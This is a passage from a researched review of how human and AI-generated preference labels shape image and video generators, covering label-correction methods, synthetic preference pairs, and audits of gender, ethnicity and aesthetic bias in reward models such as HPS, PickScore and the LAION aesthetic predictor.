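Nearly all of the gap came from what the labelers were asked to judge, rather than from an AI judge being more prudish or careful than people. GPT-4V had explicit instructions to rate harmlessness, while Pick-a-Pic's users had no criteria and HPDv2's annotators were mainly asked to judge looks. In an experiment reported in the appendix, the researchers removed the harmlessness ratings and trained the reward model on the other three. The detector then flagged 20.2% of the images, almost the same result as with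 the human labels.

In one example from the dataset, the harmlessness rating turns a win into a tie. The prompt was for minimalist summertime architecture in the style of two artists. One image got 5 for following the prompt, 4 for aesthetics and 5 for fidelity, but only 3 for harmlessness, because GPT-4V flagged implied nudity in a figure by a window. Another image got 4, 4, 4 and 5, in the same order, so both average 4.25. Without the harmlessness rating, the first image would win by 4.67 to 4.

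Paid annotators can answer the same question, and under ImageRewardDB's guide, harmful content already counted against an image. A developer who wants a safer generator could use human or AI labels, though their prices differ.

Removing the other criteria one at a time had much smaller effects. In human comparisons of prompt-following, aesthetics and fidelity, the win rate on each criterion fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points when the ratings for that criterion were removed. Each drop was within the margin of error, although all three were in the expected direction.

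### The same pairs with different labels

VisionPrefer has its own prompts and images as well as its own labels. A cleaner test of the labels keeps the same image pairs and replaces only the labels. The Diffusion-DPO paper does this with Pick-a-Pic, using automatic scorers instead of the app users' choices. A 2025 survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, describes the results as comparable to those from human labels.

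This controls for the prompts and images, but the replacement labels may still depend on human judgments. Scorers such as PickScore and HPS v2 were trained on human choices, in PickScore's case those in Pick-a-Pic itself. If one of them relabels the pairs, the generator still learns human preferences, in a smoothed form. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of reuse double-dipping. The majority-vote relabelling in the Adaptive-DPO study had the same problem.

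*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) keeps the human label and adds four automatic ones. For each Pick-a-Pic pair, the training data record whether an image won, lost or tied according to the app user, an aesthetic predictor, CLIP, HPS v2 and PickScore. The generator receives all five outcomes during training, so an image can win on looks and lose on matching the prompt, a difference that a single label would hide. The experiment doesn't test whether the automatic labels would work without the human one.

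Pham and colleagues ran the most informative recent comparison. They took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and kept the human labels on a quarter of them. For the other 3,750, they compared using the human labels with using labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal model from Alibaba that had not been trained on these preferences, and kept everything else the same. They repeated the experiment with 5,000 pairs from HPDv2.

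Qwen agreed with the human labels on 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPDv2 pairs. Both rates are higher than GPT-4V's 70%, probably because the researchers had used PickScore to choose the pairs, which removed many of the unclear ones. With 83% agreement, switching to Qwen's labels reversed about 640 of the 5,000 labels, or 13%.

About 20 raters compared roughly 800 pairs of images from the two generators, without knowing which generator made which image. Excluding ties, they preferred the generator with all-human labels 57.3% of the time for visual quality, 58.6% for following the prompt and 56.3% overall. All three results are statistically reliable. On HPDv2, where only about 5% of the labels changed, the two generators had similar automatic scores.

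So human labels still had a moderate advantage when the images, prompts and training method were identical, though a judge newer than Qwen2.5-VL might narrow it. The experiment never removed all the human labels. A quarter of the pairs kept theirs in the main comparison, and a generator trained on Qwen's labels alone might have done worse.

The disagreements followed a pattern. According to Pham and colleagues, Qwen favoured images with a coherent scene and a consistent style, and gave too little weight to words such as "8k" and "hyper-detailed" that ask for photographic realism. People cared more about realism, even when an image missed some details of the requested style. The generator trained on the mixed labels often made more illustrated-looking pictures. The paper supports this with sample images rather than a count, so this evidence is weaker than the rest, but collecting more AI labels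 wouldn't remove a bias of this kind.

### Correcting an AI judge with some human labels

If the judge's errors have a pattern, a small set of human labels can reveal it. The method in the same paper, DeDPO, uses this idea. Call the AI label g and the human label z, each equal to 1 if the second image wins and 0 if the first does. A pair without a human label has g as its training target. A pair with both has the target

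g + 2(z − g)

When the two labels agree, the target is the human label. When the AI judge chose the first image and the person chose the second, the target is deliberately set above the human label, at 2. At the start of training, this target pushes the generator three times as hard as an ordinary label does.

The overshoot makes up for mistakes that no one has checked. Each training batch contains equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels, so the average target for a given kind of pair is

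½ · g + ½ · [g + 2(z − g)] = z

The AI label cancels out however poor the AI judge is, but only if the pairs with human labels are a random sample of all the pairs. A developer who had people label only the hardest pairs would need different weights.

| Labels on the Pick-a-Pic pairs | PickScore, SD 1.5 | HPSv3, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | HPSv3, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 4.99 | 22.57 | 6.53 |
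| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen | 21.71 | 5.07 | 22.61 | 6.71 |
| The same, with DeDPO | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.83 | 6.99 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 5.15 | 22.84 | 7.01 |

Adding 3,750 uncorrected Qwen labels slightly lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore. With the correction, the same labels let both generators match the results of all-human training. The spread over 15 random seeds was under 0.02 for PickScore and about 0.07 for HPSv3. However, the paper lists the seeds with its image-generation settings, so separate training runs might differ by more.

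DeDPO did less well with people than on reward-model scores. People preferred it to the uncorrected mixture in 57.3% of comparisons for visual quality and 54.1% overall. But they preferred the all-human version to DeDPO in 54.0% of overall comparisons, a borderline statistically significant result. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO had scored marginally higher than all-human training on PickScore, but reward models can't reliably determine which method is better when the difference is this small.

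Adding more labelled pairs didn't always help, and the choice of pairs mattered whether humans or an AI labelled them. With the number of human labels fixed at 1,250, the uncorrected mixture of human and AI labels did best with 8,800 AI-labelled pairs and got worse as more were added. Results from training on human labels alone also got worse as the researchers added pairs that PickScore ranked lower.

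### Swapping one human dataset for another

To judge a difference between human and AI labels, it helps to know how much human datasets differ from one another. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) tuned two generators on three human-labelled datasets, using two training methods. Their "OpenPref" is the Hugging Face community's dataset of 7,459 pairs from two recent generators. DSPO is a training method related to DPO. The table shows win rates against the untuned generator on Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over five automatic scores.

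| Training labels | DPO, SD 1.5 | DSPO, SD 1.5 | DPO, SDXL | DSPO, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 53.5% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 58.3% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 52.0% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| OpenPref | 50.1% | 65.6% | 47.3% | 50.0% |

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with DPO, HPDv2 gave the best result and OpenPref the worst, but with DSPO the order was reversed. Changing the method moved the OpenPref result by more than 15 points, while changing the dataset never moved a result by more than about 8. In a study that used only one of these methods, either dataset could have appeared to be the better source of labels, depending on the method.

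The DPO runs may also have been weak. A separate Diffusion-DPO baseline in the paper, presumably the original team's released model, scored 56.9% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 59.4% with SDXL. It was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so the training settings alone seem to account for a gap of 5 to 7 points.

### Real photographs and degraded copies

Some researchers do without a judge by constructing pairs in which the better image is known in advance. Chen and colleagues started with professional photographs from HPDv3 and dropped the less colourful ones. For each photograph, one model found the most eye-catching part, and an old Stable Diffusion model repainted it, usually badly. The original is treated as the preferred image. Because the two images differ only in the repainted part, the generator can learn from that specific flaw.

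Training directly on these pairs had little effect, because photographs differ too much from the generator's images. The team therefore added a first stage from *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). This stage treats the photographs as good examples and the generator's current images as bad ones, and trains the generator until the difference shrinks. The second stage applies Diffusion-DPO to the constructed pairs. The original version of the first-stage method used 500 Pick-a-Pic images as its good examples, selected with a preference metric from about a million.

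The table compares 512 such pairs with the full Pick-a-Pic dataset. DeQA is an automatic measure of perceived image quality.

| Training data | PickScore, SD 1.5 | HPSv3, SD 1.5 | DeQA, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SD 3.5 | HPSv3, SD 3.5 | DeQA, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
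| 512 photographs with degraded copies | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

The small dataset, with 512 pairs, matches or beats the large one on every score here. The 18 people who compared images for 60 prompts also preferred the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on photographs.

The method needs no new human labels, but it still relies on old ones to choose the training data and for most of the evaluation. The HPDv3 team had filtered the photographs for aesthetic appeal when collecting them, and Chen and colleagues kept the 512 whose originals had the highest PickScore. HPSv3 also scores the results generously, because it was trained on HPDv3, which includes professional photographs like these. The largest gain in the table, from 10.03 to 12.77, is in the HPSv3 score.

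Bansal and colleagues apply a similar idea to generated images. Their method, PrefLens, makes 100 damaged versions of the image that people preferred in each OpenPref pair, with 3 to 11 changes such as noise, blurring, warping, heavy compression or a missing region. It then uses ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor to drop versions too close to the original and choose a varied set from the rest.

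With DPO, this raised the average win rate from 50.1% to 69.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 47.3% to 73.7% for SDXL. Two of the five scores come from the scorers that had selected the damaged images, and a third comes from another version of the same aesthetic predictor. But three human annotators also favored PrefLens when they ranked images from the untuned generator, the OpenPref version and the PrefLens version. They gave PrefLens between 49% and 78% of first places, depending on the generator and the prompts, compared with 33% for an even split.

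The type of damage matters greatly. When the researchers used AugMix, a standard set of mild image alterations, SDXL's average win rate with DPO fell to 20.0%. Many of the altered copies looked almost the same as the originals, so the generator was learning to avoid good images.

PrefLens depends on a human choice for every original, but it isn't clear how much that choice contributes. A sharp picture is better than a blurred copy of itself whether or not anyone preferred it to some other picture. Training on rejected images paired with damaged copies of themselves would test this, but the paper's baselines don't include it. If the results were similar, the model would be learning general image quality and very little about taste.

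### Altered prompts and reconstructed captions

Pairs can also differ in the text. In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) pair one image with two captions, a correct one and one that a language model has altered, for instance by changing "inside" to "outside". The DPO loss then trains the generator to make the image more likely under the correct caption than under the altered one. This training eventually damaged the images, so the team had to limit the effect of the altered captions.

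The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was first fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a million captioned images from DALL·E 3. This step produced most of the improvement. On HPDv2 prompts, the resulting images received a higher PickScore than the untuned model's in 76.3% of comparisons, and the altered captions raised that to 83.3%. The first gain depended on examples from a much stronger image generator.

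Cheng Xian and colleagues also compare their method with training on human preferences from Pick-a-Pic. Their own version trains on the winning image from each pair, which app users chose, although they describe it as using no human annotation. Training on the winners without altered captions scored 70.2% by PickScore and 76.4% by ImageReward, and adding the altered captions gave 70.6% and 75.8%. The only clearer gain was on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, where the score rose from 61.2% to 62.6%. This is roughly what one would expect, since a wrong caption can teach a generator what words mean but not which of two faithful pictures looks better.

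Cycle consistency is another way to check the match. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, generate an image from a prompt, have a captioning model describe it, and measure how close the description is to the prompt:

score = similarity(prompt, caption of the image)

If the prompt specifies three red boats and the image has two, the caption will probably mention two, and the score drops. The team made 12 images for each of several thousand long, detailed prompts and marked the higher-scoring image in each pair as preferred. This gave 468,000 image pairs. Running the cycle in the other direction gave 398,000 caption pairs.

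The raw scores agreed with human choices on 60.5% of HPDv2 pairs and 59.8% of Pick-a-Pic pairs. CycleReward, a reward model that learned from these scores by training on the image pairs, agreed on 68.3% and 66.2%, respectively. A single caption can miss things or describe them in odd words, and training on many pairs averages out some of that noise. CycleReward's result on Pick-a-Pic is close to the 67.1% that Wu and colleagues reported for VP-Score, but its result on HPDv2 is 11 points lower than VP-Score's.

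In the same comparison, GPT-4o agreed with ImageRewardDB only 24.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties or unusable answers probably counted as errors, so the figure is a poor measure of GPT-4o's judgement. Bahng and colleagues report that training with Diffusion-DPO on their pairs improved image generation and was competitive with training on human labels.

A caption of a portrait is unlikely to mention a sixth finger or muddy colours. Cycle consistency can replace human labels for what an image shows, which people mostly agree on, but it provides almost no information about the qualities on which their tastes differ.

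### Do generated pairs teach artefacts and a uniform style?

Chen and colleagues complain that models trained on preference labels for generated images pick up those images' faults, and their results partly support this. Training on Pick-a-Pic raised the DeQA quality score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 3.70 to 3.78 but lowered that of the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 4.09 to 3.96. Pick-a-Pic's images came from generators about as good as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the preferred images could be better than the older model's usual output but still worse than the newer model's.

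But the faults come from low-quality images, not from generated images in general. The researchers reran their two-stage method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with generated images as the winners. Some came from Pick-a-Pic, and others had received many reactions on Civitai, a site where people share AI images.

| Winning images | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
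| Professional photographs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Pick-a-Pic images | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Popular Civitai images | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The Civitai images beat the photographs on all three scores, including quality. PickScore was trained only on generated images and may favour their look, which would partly explain its ranking. The DeQA scores are harder to explain this way. Pick-a-Pic images did not improve quality, while good generated images improved it at least as much as photographs did.

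The claim about uniform style concerns reward models more than preference pairs. Chen and colleagues found that tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Flow-GRPO raised preference scores but made the images more alike in style. They measured this with a benchmark's stylisation score, which doesn't directly compare a generator's images with one another, so much of their argument depends on the sample images.

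*Pref-GRPO* tuned FLUX.1-dev on the same 5,000 prompts with different rewards. HPS v2, which learned from paid annotators, pushed the model towards a single oversaturated look, while UnifiedReward, an AI judge, pushed it towards a dark one. Adding CLIP to HPS v2 reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it. The generator made its own training images in every run, so the pictures in a reward model's dataset could affect it only through the scores. When the researchers rewarded images for winning comparisons within their group, instead of using raw scores, FLUX kept its original style.

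## Audits that trace bias from dataset to reward model to output

An oversaturated style, like the one HPS v2 gave FLUX, is visible in a handful of images. A change in which people appear is harder to notice because each picture may look fine on its own. Researchers have to count across many outputs to find it and take similar measurements at earlier stages to explain it. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this for gender and ethnicity in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, examining the human choices in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, the scores of reward models trained on such choices, and the output of a video generator tuned with those reward models. Developers often tune video generators with image reward models, which score single frames.

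### Gender in the human choices

The study covers 42 verbs, such as "bake", "fish", "pray" and "sweep", that earlier research had linked to a gender or an ethnic group. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out the verb and any mention of gender or ethnicity in each prompt, and three open multimodal models labelled the people in the images. This left 28,783 comparisons from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. For each verb, Cai and colleagues then recorded which gender won more often in pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other. Men won more often for 18 of 26 verbs in HPDv2, while women won more often for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

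These counts are weak evidence. If each verb were equally likely to favour men or women, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's 18 to 8 would occur 7.6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's 11 to 7 would occur 48% of the time. So HPDv2 may lean towards men, but the Pick-a-Pic split could easily be chance. The difference between the two datasets is also borderline (p ≈ 0.07 by an exact test). Counting verbs also gives a verb with a few dozen pairs the same weight as a verb with thousands. The share of all man-woman pairs that men won would be a much stronger test, but the paper doesn't report it.

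Prompts that specify gender are another problem. If a prompt asks for a man on a bicycle, an annotator who rejects a picture of a woman is following the prompt, not expressing a preference for men. The paper has no separate count for prompts that left gender open.

### The gender score of a reward model

To test the reward models, Cai and colleagues generated the images themselves with FLUX, which gave them much more control. They made 100 images for each prompt, such as "An East Asian woman is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen", and the prompts covered every combination of the 42 verbs, seven ethnic groups and several gender terms. The reward models then scored the images of men and women against a prompt that said "person" in place of the gender term. Images of either gender fit that prompt equally well, so a reward model that judged only quality and match to the prompt should give them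 similar scores.

The researchers put each reward model's scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The gender score is then

gender score = average for images of men − average for images of women

A score of 0 means no difference, and a positive score means images of men score higher. It can exceed 1 because it is measured in standard deviations.

HPSv2.0, the original HPS v2 model, had a gender score of +0.60. If the scores for each gender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1, a random image of a man would score higher than a random image of a woman 66% of the time. PickScore's gender score was −0.12, which corresponds to 47%, and HPSv2.1's was −0.10.

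All three reward models started as copies of CLIP, whose gender score was −0.07, so their differences from CLIP show the effect of preference training. That training raised HPSv2.0's score by 0.68, far more than chance could explain. The average change for PickScore and HPSv2.1 was 0.04 or less and not statistically significant (p = 0.41 and p = 0.62). PickScore's slight lean towards women therefore came mostly from CLIP, not from app users' choices.

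PickScore changed more for some ethnic groups than it did on average. Compared with CLIP, its gender score moved towards women by 0.25 for images of Latino people and towards men by 0.20 for images of Indian people. In Cai and colleagues' table, only HPSv2.0 favoured the same gender in all seven ethnic groups, scoring men higher in each, although they describe the reward models' gender preferences as consistent across groups.

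The contrast between the two HPS versions is hard to explain. HPSv2.1 was trained on a newer dataset that its developers never released, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed the annotators, the images or the instructions.

### Gender in the tuned videos

The last stage used a fast version of VideoCrafter-2, an open video generator. Cai and colleagues tuned a separate copy with each reward model, then prompted each copy for videos of people doing the 42 activities. The prompts specified an ethnic group but not a gender, and each copy made ten videos per prompt. Three multimodal models labelled the person in 16 frames of every video, and a majority vote decided the label. The gender labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators for 99.0% of the videos the annotators checked.

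For the videos, the paper's gender metric is

(men − women) / (men + women)

which runs from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men). Adding 1 and halving the result gives the share of men, which is easier to read.

| Reward model used for tuning | Its gender score on matched images | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

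The outputs shifted in the direction of the reward models' scores, and all three changes are statistically significant. The sizes of the changes match the scores less well. The share was already 90%, so HPSv2.0 could raise it only a little, but HPSv2.1 and PickScore surprisingly lowered it by 21 to 29 points even though their scores were only slightly biased in that direction.

Some of that drop may not come from the reward models. During tuning, the generator also trained on clips from WebVid-10M, a video collection in which slightly fewer than half of the people doing these activities are men. That could pull a generator whose videos show 90% men towards balance. Tuning one copy with CLIP as the reward and another with no reward would show how large this effect is, but the paper reports neither. WebVid can't explain the gap between HPSv2.0 and the others, though, since every copy trained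 on it.

HPSv2.1 might also favour women through some other feature. In the tests by Mannering and colleagues, it had the strongest preference for attractive faces, and optimising for its score turned many male faces female.

The share of men didn't fall in two published video generators tuned with reward models. T2V-Turbo-V1, a version of VideoCrafter-2 tuned with HPSv2.1 and two models that compare videos with text, had 92% men, up from 88% for VideoCrafter-2. HPSv2.1 had cut the share to 61% when used alone, but didn't reduce it as part of this mixture. InstructVideo, tuned from ModelScope with HPSv2.0, had 76% men, compared with 74% for ModelScope, a difference that could be chance. Developers who combine several rewards, as most now do, can't assume that the output will follow the bias of any one of them.

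Cai and colleagues also found that a person's apparent gender changed less often during a video after tuning. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which all 16 frames got the same gender label rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. They describe this as bias becoming more persistent, but any reduction in flicker would have the same effect, whatever the mix of people, so the result is better evidence of smoother video than of stronger bias.

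### The same pairs with opposite labels

The paper's decisive experiment uses artificial preferences. Cai and colleagues paired every FLUX image of a man with every image of a woman for the same activity and ethnic group, which gave 2.94 million pairs. The man always won in one dataset and the woman in the other. They added about 538,000 HPDv2 pairs without faces to both datasets. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from CLIP, and used each model to tune the video generator.

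The reward model trained to prefer men had a gender score of +1.53, and its generator produced 98% men. The one trained to prefer women scored −0.74, and its generator produced 65% men. Both used the same prompts, images, network and training method, so the 33-point difference in output must come from the labels, apart from random variation between training runs. None of the comparisons between human datasets isolates the effect of the labels this well.

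It shows that labels can change who appears in the output, but not how much real labels do so, because no group of annotators picks the same gender in every pair. Even with labels this extreme, almost two-thirds of the people in the videos were men. HPSv2.1 brought that share even lower, although its gender score was much closer to zero, so the gender score is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

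The researchers suggest using such a reward model to correct a generator that shows too many men. They argue that a neutral reward model would only reinforce the existing imbalance, though they didn't train one to check. Mixing the two kinds of label in different proportions might allow finer control, and they leave the choice of proportion to developers and the communities affected. They don't report whether the correction made the videos look worse.

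### Ethnicity in the same audit

The evidence on ethnicity is much weaker. Cai and colleagues report a strong preference for White people in both datasets because White people appeared in 43.34% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40.08% of those in Pick-a-Pic. But these shares don't account for how often each group was shown. If 43% of all the images in HPDv2 showed White people, annotators who ignored ethnicity would produce the same figure. If the share was 50%, annotators would have chosen White people less often than expected. Settling this would require a win rate for each group, which the paper does not report.

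The reward models' scores also count against a strong preference. Here the images showed people of a stated ethnic group, and the scoring prompt said only "a person". The researchers converted each group's average score s into a share:

share of group e = exp(s of group e) / sum of exp(s) over all seven groups

A model with no preference would give each group 14.3%. White people got 16.1% from CLIP, 15.0% from PickScore, 12.4% from HPSv2.1 and 10.1% from HPSv2.0. Training on HPDv2 therefore lowered the scores of White people relative to the other groups. The 43% figure probably reflects the images in HPDv2 more than the choices of its annotators.

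For the videos, the paper subtracts an even share from each group's actual share. This metric can be misleading because the even share depends on how many groups appear. Before tuning, four groups appeared, so an even share was 25%. After tuning with HPSv2.0, only two appeared, so an even share was 50%. The excess of White people fell from 64 points to 37 because Black and East Asian people had disappeared from the videos, so the drop doesn't show an improvement.

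| Reward model used for tuning | White people in the videos | Groups that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 89% | 4 |
| HPSv2.0 | 87% | 2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 93% | 2 |
| PickScore | 88% | 5 |

The figures, converted back into plain shares, barely changed and show no clear link with the reward models' scores. The automatic labels are also less reliable here, since they matched the human majority on ethnicity for only 83.3% of the videos checked.

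The paper's text makes stronger claims than its tables support. It describes the videos made after tuning with PickScore as the most equitable, but the chance that two videos showed people from different groups was about 15% both before and after tuning. It also reports that HPSv2.1 greatly reduced the number of Latino people, citing a score of −0.4352, but in the table that number is the change in the gender metric for videos of Latino people. When no ethnicity was specified, the videos showed no Latino people even before tuning.

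### Starting noise and sexualised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues studied how reward models change a single image. They used ReNO to adjust the starting noise over 100 iterations per image, with one reward model at a time. The generators were SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

The first test used prompts for full-body photos of women and men from six ethnic groups in everyday situations, such as eating pizza, riding a bike or standing next to a sheep. A classifier sorted each image into one of four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and the researchers counted everything above the lowest level as unsafe. With PickScore as the reward, the share of unsafe images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore with PixArt-α had the largest increase of any combination of reward model and generator, at 25 points.

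A classifier might flag a woman more readily than a man wearing the same amount of clothing, so the researchers also measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin. PickScore raised this share 2.3 times as much for women as for men, close to the ratio of 2.7 for unsafe images. Sample images show clothes disappearing and poses becoming sexualised during optimisation, although the prompts included no request for this.

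The result is consistent with the sexual content in Pick-a-Pic, but it doesn't prove that the app users' choices caused it. ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor showed a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo, even though ImageReward's annotators had instructions to penalise harmful content. Some of the effect may also come from the generators.

### Subjects who turn White

The second test asked whether a reward model changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. The researchers needed starting images of, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The generators seldom made such images unprompted, so the researchers searched for noise that would produce them:

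1. They used FLUX to make three reference images for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation.
2. Starting from random noise, they adjusted it for 200 iterations so that the image resembled the references according to CLIP, with the gender still in the prompt.
3. They removed the gender from the prompt and continued for another 200 iterations.

They then ran ReNO from this noise and again used CLIP to classify race and gender before and after the run. For each group, they averaged CLIP's representations of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. They gave each generated image the label of the closest average.

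With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of subjects who started as non-White ended up classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of female subjects to male, and CLIP changed more than 26%.

The best evidence that the reward models contributed to the shift towards White subjects comes from running the optimisation in reverse, to lower the reward. Non-White subjects then mostly kept their classification, and with HPS and ImageReward some others became Black. If the generator were simply returning to its default of drawing White doctors whenever the carefully chosen noise was disturbed, lowering the reward should have turned people White too.

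### Scores for matched images

To look for the cause in the scores themselves, Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing collections of matched images. In each set, the same scene or face appears with people of different races and genders. The matching isn't perfect, since earrings, facial hair or the background sometimes change as well. For each reward model and prompt, the researchers fitted

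score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

where β₂ is the average score difference between women and men, and β₃ captures any gender difference that varies by race. They also ranked the racial groups within each set.

HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. They did so even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so the ranking doesn't depend on associating White people with good qualities. VQAScore, which uses a multimodal model to check whether an image shows what the prompt describes, ranked images of White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. That pattern looks more like an ordinary stereotype.

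Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. On the collection of faces, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were occupations, though the paper doesn't give the share of occupations among all its prompts, so it is hard to tell how unusual this figure is. The gaps also tracked US employment statistics, with men's faces scoring higher for jobs that mostly men do and women's faces scoring higher for jobs that mostly women do. However, men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do, while the reverse did not happen.

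The gaps shrank when the images showed uniforms and workplaces as well as faces, which suggests that a reward model relies on gender when it has little else to connect a person with a job. A model may learn to do this without preference votes. The test included CLIP and VQAScore, which learned from captions or questions about images, and a network can learn from captions alone that the word "nurse" usually goes with a picture of a woman.

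### Why the audits disagree about ethnicity

In Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, HPS ranked White people first and turned nearly nine in ten non-White subjects White. Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that both versions of HPS gave White people below-average scores and that tuning hardly changed White people's share of the videos.

Different starting points explain only part of the disagreement about outputs. Abdel Magid and colleagues forced the generator to begin with non-White people, which left plenty of room for change, whereas the video generator showed 89% White people before tuning. But if tuning had turned 89.2% of the remaining non-White people White, the share of White people would have risen to about 99%. It ended at 87% with HPSv2.0 and 93% with HPSv2.1.

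Noise optimisation with ReNO is also a stronger test than tuning. It raises the score of one image over 100 iterations and only lightly constrains the noise. Tuning changes the weights for all prompts together, and the video generator was learning from real clips at the same time. A preference too weak to shift a tuned generator's overall output could still transform an individual image under ReNO.

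How the researchers classified people could also matter. The Chicago Face Database labels used by Abdel Magid and colleagues cover four groups: Asian, Black, Latino and White. A face that most viewers would call Middle Eastern has to go into one of these, quite possibly White. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Middle Eastern people got the highest HPSv2.0 scores of any group. If HPS pushed faces in that direction, the same change could appear as a drift towards White people in the first audit and a preference for Middle Eastern people in the second, though nobody has tested this.

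Another risk is that using CLIP as the classifier overstates the drift. HPS is a retrained copy of CLIP, so optimising for HPS might change an image's CLIP representation more than its visible appearance. The sample images do show visible changes, and ImageReward, which has a different underlying network, also produced a large drift. Human viewers still need to check the exact percentages.

Noise and video play no part in scoring a fixed image, so the scores themselves must disagree for some other reason. One possibility is that the images differ. Cai and colleagues scored people in the middle of an activity, where FLUX may have changed the kitchen or the light along with the person's ethnicity. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored faces and people at work, with prompts about character or occupation. They also don't state which version of HPS they used, and Cai and colleagues' results on gender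 show how much the versions can differ. Scoring both sets of images with both versions would be an easy way to find out which of these differences matters.

For now, the drift under ReNO is good evidence that optimising against some reward models can erase a person's ethnicity, but not that a generator tuned with one of those reward models will show fewer non-White people.

### The taste built into the LAION aesthetic predictor

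Human ratings can influence generated images even before preference tuning. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's representation of an image, without any prompt, and estimates how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select images for the dataset on which Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers still use it to score generated images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) investigated which images the predictor scores highly and who supplied its training ratings.

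They first compared captions in the full selection, about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5, with those of the roughly 625,000 images that scored 6.5 or more. For each word they calculated

PMI = log( share of captions with the word in the top group / share expected by chance )

Words for women had the highest value of all the identity terms, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were less common in the top group than expected. The top group had 15,706 captions that mentioned a woman or women, 102 with "gay" or "gays", and none with "non-binary".

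Captions are a rough guide to what an image shows. The search for "white" would also match a white dress or a black-and-white photograph. Pictures with "woman" in the caption may also be more likely to be professional portraits, in which case the predictor could be responding to the photography.

The researchers then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 showed Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian works, or anything from the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western art and for the Japanese art that Western artists admired.

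The type of object probably explains much of it. Greek and Roman art, a major part of the Western tradition, had the lowest median score of any department, and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects reached 6.5. Photographs of vases and statues scored badly wherever the objects came from. The researchers acknowledge that the predictor's bias toward flat, realistic pictures may be part of the reason, but comparing only paintings across cultures would have separated the effect of culture from that of medium.

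Scores for a collection of 81,444 mostly Western paintings and other artworks give clearer evidence that the predictor favors realism. Of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 by Picasso did, and none of 479 by Salvador Dalí. The results fit less well with the paper's argument that the predictor reproduces a "male gaze". Only three of 1,923 nude paintings (0.2%) reached 6.5, compared with about 3% of the whole collection.

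The predictor's bias toward realism is unsurprising given its training data. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, where each had around 210 ratings. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the rest were pictures containing text or logos, rated by 18 volunteers. Most images in these two smaller sets had only one rating. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and chose how to combine the datasets by looking at the results and following his own taste.

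Members voted on how good a photograph was for the contest's theme, which is narrower than how beautiful it was. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. Voters disagreed more about unconventional photographs, but the predictor learned only from the average vote, which hides that disagreement.

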